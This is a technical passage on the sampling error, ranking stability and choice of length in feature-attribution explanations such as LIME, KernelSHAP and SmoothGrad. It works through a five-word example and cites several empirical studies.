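Burger and colleagues leave the source of the instability to future work. Sampling error of the kind derived above would account for the general pattern, though they do not report the residuals needed to check this. They also argue that an earlier test of LIME's robustness to altered texts greatly overstated how much LIME reacts to the alterations, because it used only 500 samples. The standard error at 500 samples is 3.2 times that at 5,000, so many of the changes in those explanations would have occurred without any change to the text.

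### The same law for Shapley values

KernelSHAP also fits a linear formula to a sample, so whatever that formula cannot fit should act as noise there too. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) explained one prediction from census data 250 times. They split the error into bias, the distance between the average of all runs and the true Shapley values, and variance, the scatter of the runs around their average. Nearly all of the error was variance. The variance times the sample size $m$ stayed constant, as it should if the standard error shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

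They could not prove that KernelSHAP is unbiased, so they built a provably unbiased variant that is easier to analyse. The variant was far worse, needing over 1,200 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy on German credit data. An unbiased estimate is right on average but can still be far off in a single run, so unbiasedness is of little use to someone who sees only one.

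Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) supplied the missing proof in *Shapley Values*, showing that KernelSHAP's errors approach a normal distribution whose variance falls as $1/m$, with a constant that depends on the squared residuals of the fit. They checked the formula on a small model with four features by computing 1,000 estimates at each of several sample sizes, and it predicted their spread well at sample sizes of 256 and above. For a linear model, the error is again zero once the samples can separate the features.

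Covert and Lee also found a way to reduce the error with little extra computation. In paired sampling, every random copy comes with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the copy drops. In the five-word document, if a copy keeps word 4 and drops word 5, its complement does the reverse, so $s_4s_5$ is the same in both. Subtracting one score from the other removes this pair term and leaves only the linear part. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any model in which features interact only in pairs. For the five-word document, four suitable copies, their complements, and the full and empty documents are enough, which makes ten runs of the model instead of 32 for all patterns. Pairing would have the same effect in the simplified version of LIME used here, but LIME's usual kernel gives a copy and its complement different weights, so the terms would no longer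 cancel exactly.

Real models also contain interactions among three or more features, which pairing does not remove in this way. Even so, on four data sets KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without pairing as with it, about nine times on average.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, improved the choice of copies further. KernelSHAP mostly draws copies that keep very few features or nearly all of them. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws every size equally often. The name comes from the leverage score, a statistical measure of how much one row of data can influence a fit. They proved that a number of model runs proportional to $d\log d$, for $d$ features, is enough for a bound of the form

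$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ are the true Shapley values, $\hat\phi$ the estimates, and $\epsilon$ an accuracy that the user chooses and pays for with more runs. The factor $\gamma$ measures how badly the best linear formula misses the model's scores. It plays the part that $\sigma^2$ played in the derivation for LIME, and in their experiments the error did grow with it.

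Musco and Witter tested the method on eight data sets with tree-based models, for which a special algorithm computes the exact Shapley values. With ten model runs per feature, the average squared error on census data was 0.4% of the squared size of the explanation, compared with 1.0% for the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP. Across all the data sets, the method cut the error by about half. Since squared error falls as $1/m$, doubling the sample size would reduce it by about as much. Musco and Witter add that Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

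### Guarantees for the ranking

A bound on the total error does not guarantee the order of the features, which is often what a reader looks at. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest weights. In the five-word document, that means a standard error of 0.004, which would easily separate words 2 and 3. It would not separate two words whose weights differ by only 0.004, and the rule does not account for differences that small.

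Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the order of the features directly. The feature with the highest estimate probably owes part of its lead to luck, so an ordinary comparison with the runner-up would confirm that lead too easily. Their test accounts for the feature being chosen for comparison because it came first. It goes down the ranking one place at a time and stops at the first place it cannot confirm. The chance that the confirmed part contains any error is at most $\alpha$, which the user chooses.

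They checked this with neural networks on five data sets. For 30 inputs from each, they computed Shapley values 50 times by two methods, and the error rate stayed within $\alpha$ in every setting. But on the German credit data with $\alpha=0.05$, the test could not confirm even the top feature for over a quarter of the inputs, and the median explanation had only one confirmed place. Allowing a 20% risk of error raised the median to two.

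A user who wants a longer confirmed list can draw more samples, but not by repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds, because each attempt gives a wrong order another chance to pass. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often one applies it. StableSHAP discards the old samples of the two features it cannot separate and draws new ones, in a number it estimates as

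$$m'=\Big(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\Big)^2\big(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\big)$$

where $\tilde\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single sample's contribution to the weight of feature $i$. With the numbers for words 2 and 3 (a gap of 0.02, variances of 0.16 and $z=1.96$), this comes to about 3,100. StableSHAP saves effort where there is nothing to settle. For one person in the census data, marital status led by such a margin that the initial 100 samples were enough. SPRT-SHAP proved very cautious. When the task was to confirm the top five features in order, it failed to do so for all the inputs in nine of the ten settings.

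Worst-case guarantees are more cautious still. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley values to decide which retrieved passages a language model should read, and bounds the error of an estimate from $M$ random orderings of $n$ passages by

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}+2\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$$

Here $B$ limits how much one passage can change the value, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The last term is the error from using a trained network in place of the true value function, and it does not shrink as $M$ grows. The method finds the right top $K$ passages if the bound is smaller than half the gap between the values ranked $K$ and $K+1$. For the top two words of the five-word document, with $B=0.40$, $\delta=0.05$ and no approximation error, this condition requires about 17,000 orderings, but 20 orderings give the right pair more than 99.9% of the time. The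 bound has to hold for all models, so it does not account for the first three words contributing the same amount in every ordering.

### What the remedies do to the error

S-LIME reduces the error by drawing more samples, and uses a test to decide how many. At each step of the selection it compares the two strongest candidates, with correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$. It accepts the leader only if

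$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat v}{m}}$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of one sample's contribution to the difference. The factor 2 is there because the question is whether a second run, with an error of its own, would give the same order. If the test fails, S-LIME multiplies the sample size by $(z_\alpha/z)^2$, where $z$ is the value the test reached, and starts again. Applied to the weights of words 2 and 3 with 1,000 samples and $\alpha=0.05$, a typical run would reach $z=0.79$ and ask for about 4,300 samples. At that size the order is wrong in 1% of runs.

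The extra samples take more computing time, with no limit if two features are tied. Zhou and colleagues set a maximum of 10,000 samples for the random forest and 100,000 for a support vector machine and for the sepsis network. When S-LIME would need more than the maximum, it runs once more without any tests and returns the resulting list. A user who does not check whether this happened may mistake an untested list for a stable one. S-LIME also compares only the top two candidates and repeats its test after each increase, so $\alpha$ is not the error rate of the whole list. Goldwasser and Hooker corrected for the number of selections by testing each of the $K$ steps at $\alpha/K$. This kept the error rate below $\alpha$, but on two of the five data sets the procedure could not confirm a top five.

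OptiLIME, the method of Visani and colleagues, widens the kernel instead. The user sets how well the surrogate must fit, for instance an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit), and the method searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. On a one-dimensional curve, Visani and colleagues found that a wider kernel made the weights more stable, as measured by their index CSI, but worsened the fit. They also explained a model that uses 79 clinical features to predict the risk of death. They reported explanations for two patients. The model was probably less linear for one of them, and that patient's explanation needed a narrower kernel and had less stable weights. The search took about two minutes per patient on a laptop.

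Part of the gain in stability is real, since a wider kernel wastes fewer samples, but changing the width also changes the question the explanation answers. Widening the kernel from 0.10 to 0.25 in the five-word document roughly triples the number of useful samples and also drops words 4 and 5 from the top three. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that a poor fit makes the explanation more global, an average over many local bends in the model. Zhou and colleagues object that the approach does not improve stability at any given width. Someone who needs an explanation at width 0.10 still has to draw more samples.

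DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, makes no random draws. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to existing rows near the input, so every run gives the same explanation. It therefore gets a perfect score on any measure of repeatability, such as VSI, but its explanations still contain error. Visani and colleagues warn that the approximation may be bad where training points are few, and Zhou and colleagues add that the method needs access to the training data, which a user of someone else's model may not have.

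Fixing the seed of ordinary LIME hides the error in the same way. With 100 samples and a fixed seed, everyone who explains the five-word document gets the same list, but there is a 36% chance that the seed puts word 3 above word 2, and repeating the run would never reveal this. Fixed samples are harmless only if they represent all the patterns well, for example when one runs the model on all 32 patterns or on a suitable set of complementary pairs.

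BayLIME, by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues (2021), adds prior knowledge, such as the result of another explanation method or an expert's view of which features matter. In the simplified setting of the five-word document, the result is a weighted average of the prior weight $\mu_j$ and LIME's estimate:

$$\beta_j^{\text{new}}=\frac{m\,\hat\beta_j+m_0\,\mu_j}{m+m_0}$$

The number $m_0$ is how many samples the prior knowledge counts for. Suppose a user draws 100 samples and sets $m_0$ to 900. If the prior has the right gap between words 2 and 3, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order drops from 36% to 0.02%. If it has the same gap the wrong way round, the order is wrong in 99.8% of runs. The scatter between runs shrinks by a factor of ten whatever the prior is, so the results are equally stable in both cases. The user therefore cannot tell from the stability of BayLIME's output whether a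 good prior has reduced the error or a bad one has concealed it. Only a large enough sample would outweigh a bad prior.

Slack and colleagues (2020) designed BayesLIME to report the uncertainty of each weight as an interval, and to estimate how many more samples would make the interval as narrow as the user wants. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a counterpart to BayesLIME that does not require a prior. The intervals keep readers from relying on differences that the sample cannot support, though they do not make the weights more accurate. With 1,000 samples, the 95% intervals for words 2 and 3 would be roughly 0.30 ± 0.025 and 0.28 ± 0.025. These overlap, so a reader would hesitate to say which word matters more. The intervals cover only the sampling error around the converged explanation, which can itself be wrong about the model.

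## How the length of an explanation changes its content

Lengthening an explanation can change the features already in it as well as add new ones. If a method uses truncation, which cuts a full ranking at $k$, the top features keep their order and weights. If it refits the surrogate to the selected features, as LIME does, their weights can change with $k$. Some selection rules can even replace features that appeared in the shorter explanation.

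Truncating an explanation is a problem when its weights are meant to add up to a particular total. The Shapley values of the five-word document, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28, add up to 0.98, which is the difference between the full document's score and the empty one's. The two largest add up to only 0.70. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) left KernelSHAP out of their comparison of short explanations for this reason.

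The Python package for SHAP avoids the gap by refitting the selected features' weights so that they add up to the full difference. If it selects words 1 and 2 and runs the model on every pattern, it splits the missing 0.28 evenly between them and reports weights of 0.54 and 0.44. These are no longer Shapley values, and word 2's weight has risen by almost half.

In LIME, the effect of refitting depends on how the method deletes words. If it tosses a separate coin for each word, the converged weights are the same at every length. But LIME for text first draws the number of words to delete, so a copy that keeps one word has probably lost few words and is more likely to keep the others too. With five words, this gives any two of them a correlation of 1/6, and in long texts the correlation approaches 1/3. If we drop the pair term, so that the model is exactly linear, and weight all samples equally,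 the converged weights are:

| Words in the surrogate | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Word 1 looks stronger in the shorter explanations because its weight includes part of the effect of omitted words that tend to be present when it is. More samples would not change this. For a method that refits, changing $k$ therefore changes the question, because the best formula with one word differs from the best formula with three.

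Short refitted explanations are also noisier because the effects of the omitted words become part of the residual. In the original example with coin-flip deletion and 1,000 samples, the standard error of word 1's weight is 0.013 if the surrogate includes the first three words and 0.018 if it includes only word 1.

### How a method picks its features

LIME offers several rules for selecting features. Forward selection starts with an empty surrogate and repeatedly adds the feature that improves the fit most, until it has $k$ features. The largest-weights rule fits all the features and keeps the $k$ with the largest absolute weights. On a given sample, both rules produce nested lists, so the top three contain the top two. But LIME defaults to forward selection for up to six features and largest weights for more, so a user who goes from six to seven switches rules without noticing.

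A third rule follows the LASSO path. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the procedure finds the feature most correlated with the scores and raises its coefficient from zero until another feature is equally correlated with what remains unexplained. It then moves both coefficients together until a third feature is equally correlated, and continues adding features in this way. In the five-word document with coin-flip deletion, word 1's coefficient reaches 0.10 before word 2 joins, and the two coefficients are 0.12 and 0.02 when word 3 is about to join. These coefficients are far too small, so LIME uses the path only to choose the words, then refits their coefficients by least squares, which gives 0.40 and 0.30. The path can also drop a feature whose coefficient returns to zero, so a longer explanation may lack a feature that a shorter one had.

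When features are independent, all three rules converge to the same lists. Correlated features can make them disagree even with unlimited samples. Suppose the sampler nearly always deletes words 2 and 3 together, as can happen when it removes whole chunks of text, and that their correlation is 0.9. Everything else in the example stays the same. The rules then give these explanations:

| Rule | One word | Two words | Three words |
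|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | word 1 (0.40) | word 2 (0.55), word 1 (0.40) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.28 |
| Forward selection | word 2 (0.55) | word 2 (0.55), word 1 (0.40) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.28 |
| LASSO path | word 2 (0.55) | word 2 (0.30), word 3 (0.28) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.28 |

When each word is fitted alone, word 2's coefficient also includes most of word 3's effect, so word 2 is selected ahead of word 1. Forward selection then adds word 1, because word 3 would explain little more. The LASSO path has raised word 2's coefficient only to 0.02 when word 3 becomes equally correlated with the remaining error, so it adds word 3 next and leaves out word 1, which has the largest effect in the model.

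Correlation between words 2 and 3 also makes the choice between them more sensitive to sampling. If their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the difference between their weights in a joint fit grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.9, limiting the risk of ranking them in the wrong order to 5% takes about 22,000 samples, compared with 2,200 if they are uncorrelated. Forward selection and the LASSO path need about 43,000 for their first choice, because word 1's effect still adds noise at that point. Zhou and colleagues add that LASSO is known to select spurious features early on the path.

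### Why a longer list can be more or less stable

The five-word document shows that stability need not fall steadily from the top of a list down. The table gives the chance that two runs of LIME select the same set of $k$ words when LIME uses the largest-weights rule and coin-flip deletion.

| Length $k$ | 500 samples | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
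| 2 | 66% | 77% | 99% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether the list of the top $k$ words is stable depends on the gap in weight between the last word on it and the first word off it. This gap is 0.10 at $k=1$ and 0.28 at $k=3$, both large compared with the sampling error. At $k=2$ the gap is only 0.02, between words 2 and 3, so the result depends on the sample size. At $k=4$ the list includes either word 4 or word 5, which have the same converged weight, so the choice between them is random at any sample size. At $k=5$ the list includes every word.

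An average Jaccard index partly hides this pattern. It is 0.80 at $k=4$, because even two runs that disagree share three of their four words, and 0.85 at $k=2$ with 1,000 samples. The values are similar, but only the second would improve with more sampling.

The artificial function that Zhou and colleagues tested, which has two pairs of similar features, shows the same pattern. LIME's index was 0.82 for the top two features and 0.79 for the top four. If only two different sets occurred at each length, the 20 runs split 17 to 3 for the top two and 10 to 10 for the top four. The two features behind the even split are nearly tied, with coefficients of 5.2 and 5. With up to 10,000 samples, S-LIME chose the same set every time.

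The sepsis network has 600 features, so some may be nearly tied at the cutoff for every length. LIME's index for one patient fell from 0.37 for the top feature to 0.26 for the top five, and for another from 0.31 to 0.18. A similar drop can occur when the model changes instead of the settings. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) compared rankings of twelve features across retrained models that predict students' answers. On one data set, the top three always agreed, while the top five had an average overlap of 0.844. A study that reports only one length can therefore make the same rankings look perfectly stable or somewhat unstable, depending on the length it reports.

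A user who can choose the length of the list can cut it where the gap between features is wide. The group version of the stability measure by Conti and colleagues finds these gaps from repeated runs. In the five-word document, the list could be cut after one or three words. This need not take many runs, because the measured distances between features changed little when Conti and colleagues varied the number of runs, although the distances seemed too large with five runs on the mobile phone data.

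### The best explanation with k features

Koriche and colleagues look for the best linear explanation that uses at most $k$ features. They represent an input $x$ as a list of features that are each +1 or −1, and an explanation as a list of weights $w$, with a weight of zero for each unused feature. The weighted features must add up exactly to the model's output, $w\cdot x=f(x)$, a condition they call anchoring. In their example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%, and a two-feature explanation is that a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

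They measure the quality of an explanation in two ways:

$$R(w)=E\Big[\tfrac14\big(f(z)-f(x)\big)^2\;\Big|\;w\cdot z=w\cdot x\Big],\qquad F(w)=E\Big[\tfrac14\big(w\cdot z-f(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

The relevance error $R$ measures how much the model's output varies among the altered inputs $z$ that match $x$ on every feature in the explanation. If an explanation gives income and debt ratio as the reasons for approving a loan, and 2% of the applicants who match on both are refused, the relevance error is 0.02. The fidelity error $F$ is the surrogate's average error over all altered inputs, which is close to what LIME minimises.

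Fitted weights rarely cancel out exactly, so in practice an input matches only if it agrees with $x$ on every listed feature. The relevance error therefore depends on which features the explanation lists and hardly at all on their weights. In the five-word document with coin-flip deletion, the error is 0.081 for word 1 alone, 0.044 for the first two words and 0.020 for the first three. Adding word 4 makes the list unstable, and the error stays at 0.020 because the pair term still varies with word 5. Adding word 5 brings the error to zero.

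Computing the relevance error exactly is out of reach for large models, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error and prove that it limits the other. They draw altered inputs in which each feature keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. At $\sigma=0$ this is a coin flip, and larger values of $\sigma$ keep the samples closer to $x$. For any anchored explanation with at most $k$ features,

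$$R(w)\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F(w)$$

For every matching input $z$, $w\cdot z$ equals $w\cdot x$, which equals $f(x)$ because of anchoring. The two errors are therefore equal on these inputs, so their average over them is at most $F$ divided by the probability of a match. An input matches if it agrees with $x$ on all $k$ features, so the probability of a match is at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$.

With five features, the factor is 32 at $\sigma=0$, 4.8 at $\sigma=1$ and 1.3 at $\sigma=3$. The bound works in only one direction, because an explanation that is wrong about inputs that do not match can have a large fidelity error but a small relevance error. Minimising fidelity error can therefore miss good explanations.

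Koriche and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on 16 data sets that had between 12 and 1,652 yes-or-no features. For ten inputs from each, they computed explanations with five non-zero weights from 5,000 samples at $\sigma=1$. One method searches exactly for the best set of features, with a two-minute limit. The other repeatedly adjusts all the weights and then keeps the nearest anchored list of $k$. Their fidelity errors agreed to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 data sets, so the exact search improved fidelity little.

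LIME stayed within the five-feature limit but failed to match the model's output at $x$ in all 160 cases. Its relevance error was higher than the exact method's on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other, and was typically 1.3 times the exact method's. Koriche and colleagues attribute the higher error to the missing anchor. But the relevance error hardly depends on the weights, so anchoring probably helps by leading to a better choice of features.

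They then varied one setting at a time on four of the data sets:

- **Length.** From $k=1$ to $k=8$, the relevance error of both new methods fell with every added feature. The proof does not guarantee this, because the factor in the bound grows with $k$. LIME's error did not fall steadily on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, and at $k=8$ it was about four times the exact method's.
- **Locality.** Raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 1.75 cut the relevance error to about a third on census data and by a factor of 1.7 on two data sets with numerical outputs. It did not help on COMPAS, where the network itself was wrong about 40% of the time.
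- **Sample size.** Between 100 and 100,000 samples, the relevance error of the new methods fell steeply at first and then levelled off, at 1,000 samples on two data sets and 5,000 on the other two.

Beyond those sample sizes, the remaining error comes from describing the model with only five coefficients, and more sampling cannot reduce it. To explain the prediction better, a user has to allow more coefficients or use a different kind of explanation.

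Even after the error levels off, the selected features may still change. In the five-word document, the relevance error is 0.044 for words 1 and 2 and 0.046 for words 1 and 3. A run that picks the second pair instead of the first has an error only 0.002 higher, but it gives the reader a different explanation. Koriche and colleagues did not report how often repeated runs selected the same features.

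### How long a text rationale should be

In research on text, an explanation is often a rationale, a set of words marked as the reason for a prediction without individual weights. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), researchers most commonly obtain one by taking the $k$ words with the highest weights. Two standard tests of a rationale, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces to DeYoung and colleagues, both depend on $k$. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when one removes the rationale, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only the rationale, and should be small. For the five-word document, whose full score is 1.18, they are:

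| Rationale | Drop when removed | Drop when only it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| word 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| words 1–2 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| words 1–3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| words 1–4 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| words 1–5 | 0.98 | 0 |

By sufficiency, three words are enough. Comprehensiveness is highest at four, because removing word 4 and leaving word 5 turns the pair term negative.

Most studies set the length of an explanation as a fixed share of the text. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) instead chooses a length for each text. Its method removes the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum, and keeps the length at which the model's output changes most. Applied to the score of the five-word document, this rule would choose four words, the only length at which the selection is always random.

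They tested the rule on film reviews, news articles, medical abstracts and reading-comprehension passages, with six ways of scoring the words. The average rationale shrank from 20% of the text to 15 or 16%, and from 10% to 7% for the medical abstracts, where they set a lower maximum. Sufficiency was usually somewhat worse, as expected of shorter rationales. Comprehensiveness improved or stayed the same for the two collections of long texts. For rationales made of scattered words in the film reviews and news articles, it never improved and was sometimes up to 20% worse. This is weak support for a rule that chooses the length by almost the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures.

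A fixed length clearly fails for the review "It's just incredibly dull." With the length fixed at 20% of the text, the rationale was only the word "incredibly". When Chrysostomou and Aletras allowed up to 40%, their method selected "incredibly dull".

Scores change with explanation length, so a comparison of methods can reflect differences in length rather than in the methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore averages scores over many values of $k$ and removes the same number of words for every method, since removing phrases would otherwise delete more text than removing single words. The knowledge-tracing study likewise bases its conclusion on a series of removals rather than on a single small $k$.

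Agreement between methods also depends on explanation length. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list earlier studies that used fixed lengths from 1 to 11 words. Their experiment used pairs of short sentences, 21 words long on average, in which human annotators had marked about four words as important. LIME and a variant of SHAP agreed well even on very short lists, while most other pairs of methods agreed more as the lists grew, partly because long lists overlap by chance. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that short lists leave out important words, while long ones include unimportant words that artificially increase agreement.

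Kamp and colleagues propose choosing $k$ from the weights. A word goes on the list if its weight is above the sentence's average and higher than the weights of the words on either side. The rule selected 4.5 words on average for the SHAP variant and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. It raised the agreement score of one gradient method by 0.10 compared with a fixed length of one word, but by only 0.02 compared with four words, and it brought no improvement over fixed lengths beyond five words. Some of the gain may come from the longer lists.

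If an explanation's length depends on the weights, sampling error in the weights can also change the length. In the five-word document, the peak rule would list only word 1, if the first word needs to exceed just its one neighbour. Words 2 and 3 also have above-average weights, but each has a lower weight than the word before it. When a run overestimates the weight of word 3 enough to exceed that of word 2, word 3 also becomes a peak, and the explanation has two words instead of one. This happens in 13% of runs with 1,000 samples.

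### How many reasons people can use

The usual argument for short explanations is that people cannot keep many things in mind. Koriche and colleagues argue for a limit of four or five features, citing psychological studies which found that people can hold about seven separate items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five that interact. Those limits come from general tests of memory and reasoning, though, and it is not obvious what counts as one item. Koriche and colleagues, in their experiments, turn a single column such as income into up to four yes-or-no features, so an explanation with five features may mention fewer than five things about a person.

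Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether shorter rationales are easier for people to understand in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*. They took 100 film reviews that their model had classified correctly and showed people only the rationale, which made up 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the text. Participants had to guess whether the review was positive. A control group saw randomly chosen words of the same total length, and no participant saw the same review twice.

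When rationales contained 10% of the review, people who saw them were right 61% of the time, slightly less than the 63% for people who saw random words. From 20% onwards, rationales were more useful than random words, and the benefit of adding text began to level off only at around 40%. Most earlier work on these reviews had used rationales of 10 to 30%.

The experiment measures how well people can work out a review's opinion from fragments, which is a different task from weighing a list of reasons. Shen and colleagues also trained a separate model for each length, so the model changed along with the explanation's length. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that the shortest rationale is the easiest to understand.

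In lending, the law also affects how many reasons an explanation includes. Regulation B, the US rule against credit discrimination, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons if they ask. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number but states that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". When a scoring system made the decision, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender that always stops at four could therefore omit a reason it has to disclose.

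The commentary also allows more than one way of ranking the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for length of employment and 25 for existing debts. If those who barely passed average 30 and 37, the shortfall is larger for debts, by 12 points to 10. If all applicants average 38 and 39, it is larger for length of employment, by 18 points to 14. With many factors, the choice of comparison group could change which four reasons the applicant is given.

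A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four factors that lowered a credit score used in the decision, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Regulation B sets no such limit, so a lender whose fourth and fifth reasons are nearly tied can list both. The applicant's letter then no longer depends on which of the two ranked higher in a particular run.

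## How other settings compare with length and sample size

Besides length and sample size, an explanation can require choosing a kernel width, a baseline, a way of dividing the image into segments and other settings. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, carried out the first systematic study of such choices for images. They tested seven methods that produce heatmaps. Two of these, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, have no settings. The other five are SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Sliding Patch and Meaningful Perturbation. Sliding Patch moves a grey square across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. Meaningful Perturbation adjusts a mask step by step to find the smallest area that, when blurred, brings the score close to zero.

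The four classifiers were two standard image networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels. The robust versions are less accurate, scoring 51% and 56% on the ImageNet test pictures, compared with 69% and 76% for the standard versions. Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 pictures that all four classifiers got right, so the study does not cover explanations of mistakes.

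They changed one setting at a time and compared the new heatmap with a reference, using Spearman's correlation, SSIM and a correlation between the directions of the edges in the two heatmaps. They also recorded how far each change moved three accuracy scores. Localisation error measures how badly the heatmap picks out the main object. Deletion tracks the classifier's score as pixels are blanked, starting with the highest-ranked, and Insertion tracks it as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order. The table averages some of their results over the two ordinary or the two robust classifiers. Its last two columns give the standard deviation of the accuracy score for one picture as the setting changes.

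| Setting changed | SSIM, ordinary | SSIM, robust | Localisation, ordinary | Insertion, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 samples | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Sliding Patch: 52 to 54 pixels | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Sliding Patch: 5 to 53 pixels | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| LIME: seed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: seed | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

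How the settings rank by effect depends on the measure. Changing LIME's random seed altered the ordinary classifiers' heatmaps more than a tenfold change in patch size did, but the patch size changed the Insertion score three times as much. Even the three similarity measures gave different results for LIME. The edge correlation stayed high across seeds, probably because a new seed doesn't move the boundaries of LIME's patches.

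Changing the size of the sliding patch by one pixel barely altered the heatmap, but it moved the localisation error by 0.09 for GoogLeNet and 0.12 for ResNet, about a quarter of the average error. If localisation counts each heatmap as a hit or a miss, as is common, between a sixth and a quarter of the pictures must have switched from one to the other. A slight shift is enough to switch a heatmap that is close to the borderline.

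Explanations of the robust classifiers were usually more stable, and their accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less on average. The exceptions were LIME, where the measures disagreed, and large changes in patch size. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust training protects a network against changes to single pixels but not against the loss of whole patches.

### What the factor of 130 means

To rank the settings, Bansal and colleagues averaged each accuracy score over all 1,735 pictures and measured how far the average moved when each setting changed. Changing LIME's number of superpixels moved the Insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of steps moved the score 74 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much.

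These ratios are misleading for a single explanation. A new seed raises the score for some pictures and lowers it for others, so most of its effect cancels in the average. If the effects on different pictures are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}\approx 42$. A change in the number of superpixels can shift many pictures in the same direction, and that shared shift does not cancel. For a single picture, the ratio is therefore closer to 130.5/42, or about 3. The same correction gives 1.8 for the number of steps and 0.4 for the blur radius. This correction counts only the shared shift, so the effect on a particular picture may well be larger.

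A result from Garreau and Mardaoui helps explain why the number of superpixels matters. They considered a model that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. When all samples count equally and the shape lies across $p$ superpixels, each of those superpixels gets a weight of $1/2^{p-1}$. A single patch covering the shape gets 1, two patches get 1/2 each and four get 1/8 each. A finer division therefore spreads the shape's importance over more patches, and with four patches the total weight also falls to 1/2.

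The size of a sliding patch has a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on an empty background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank heatmap, because hiding so little of the ball did not affect the classifier. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches highlighted an area larger than the ball. A user can't avoid both errors without knowing the object's size.

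Meaningful Perturbation's results depend on when the search stops. In one example, using the ordinary ResNet and a picture of a couch, the mask was stable after 209 and 379 steps but noisy after 289 and 449. The default is 300. With the robust ResNet, the search settled within about ten steps. A larger blur radius scattered the heatmap for the ordinary network but made it smoother and more compact for the robust one.

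### Why SmoothGrad made two classifiers look alike

Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet with the plain gradient of the robust ResNet. As they raised the number of samples from 0 (the plain gradient) to 800, the average SSIM between the two rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. The trend held for all three similarity measures and for the two versions of GoogLeNet. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals while it computes the gradient, raised the SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377.

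Only one of the two heatmaps was smoothed, which makes the result easier to understand. Let $a$ be the ordinary network's converged SmoothGrad heatmap, $b$ the robust network's gradient, and $e$ the noise in a single sample. With $n$ samples, the correlation between the two heatmaps is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(b)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(e)/n}}$$

As $n$ grows, the noise term disappears and any positive correlation rises, even though neither network has changed. The robust network's gradient already showed recognisable outlines, such as a goblet's, so a cleaner heatmap of the same picture could easily resemble that gradient.

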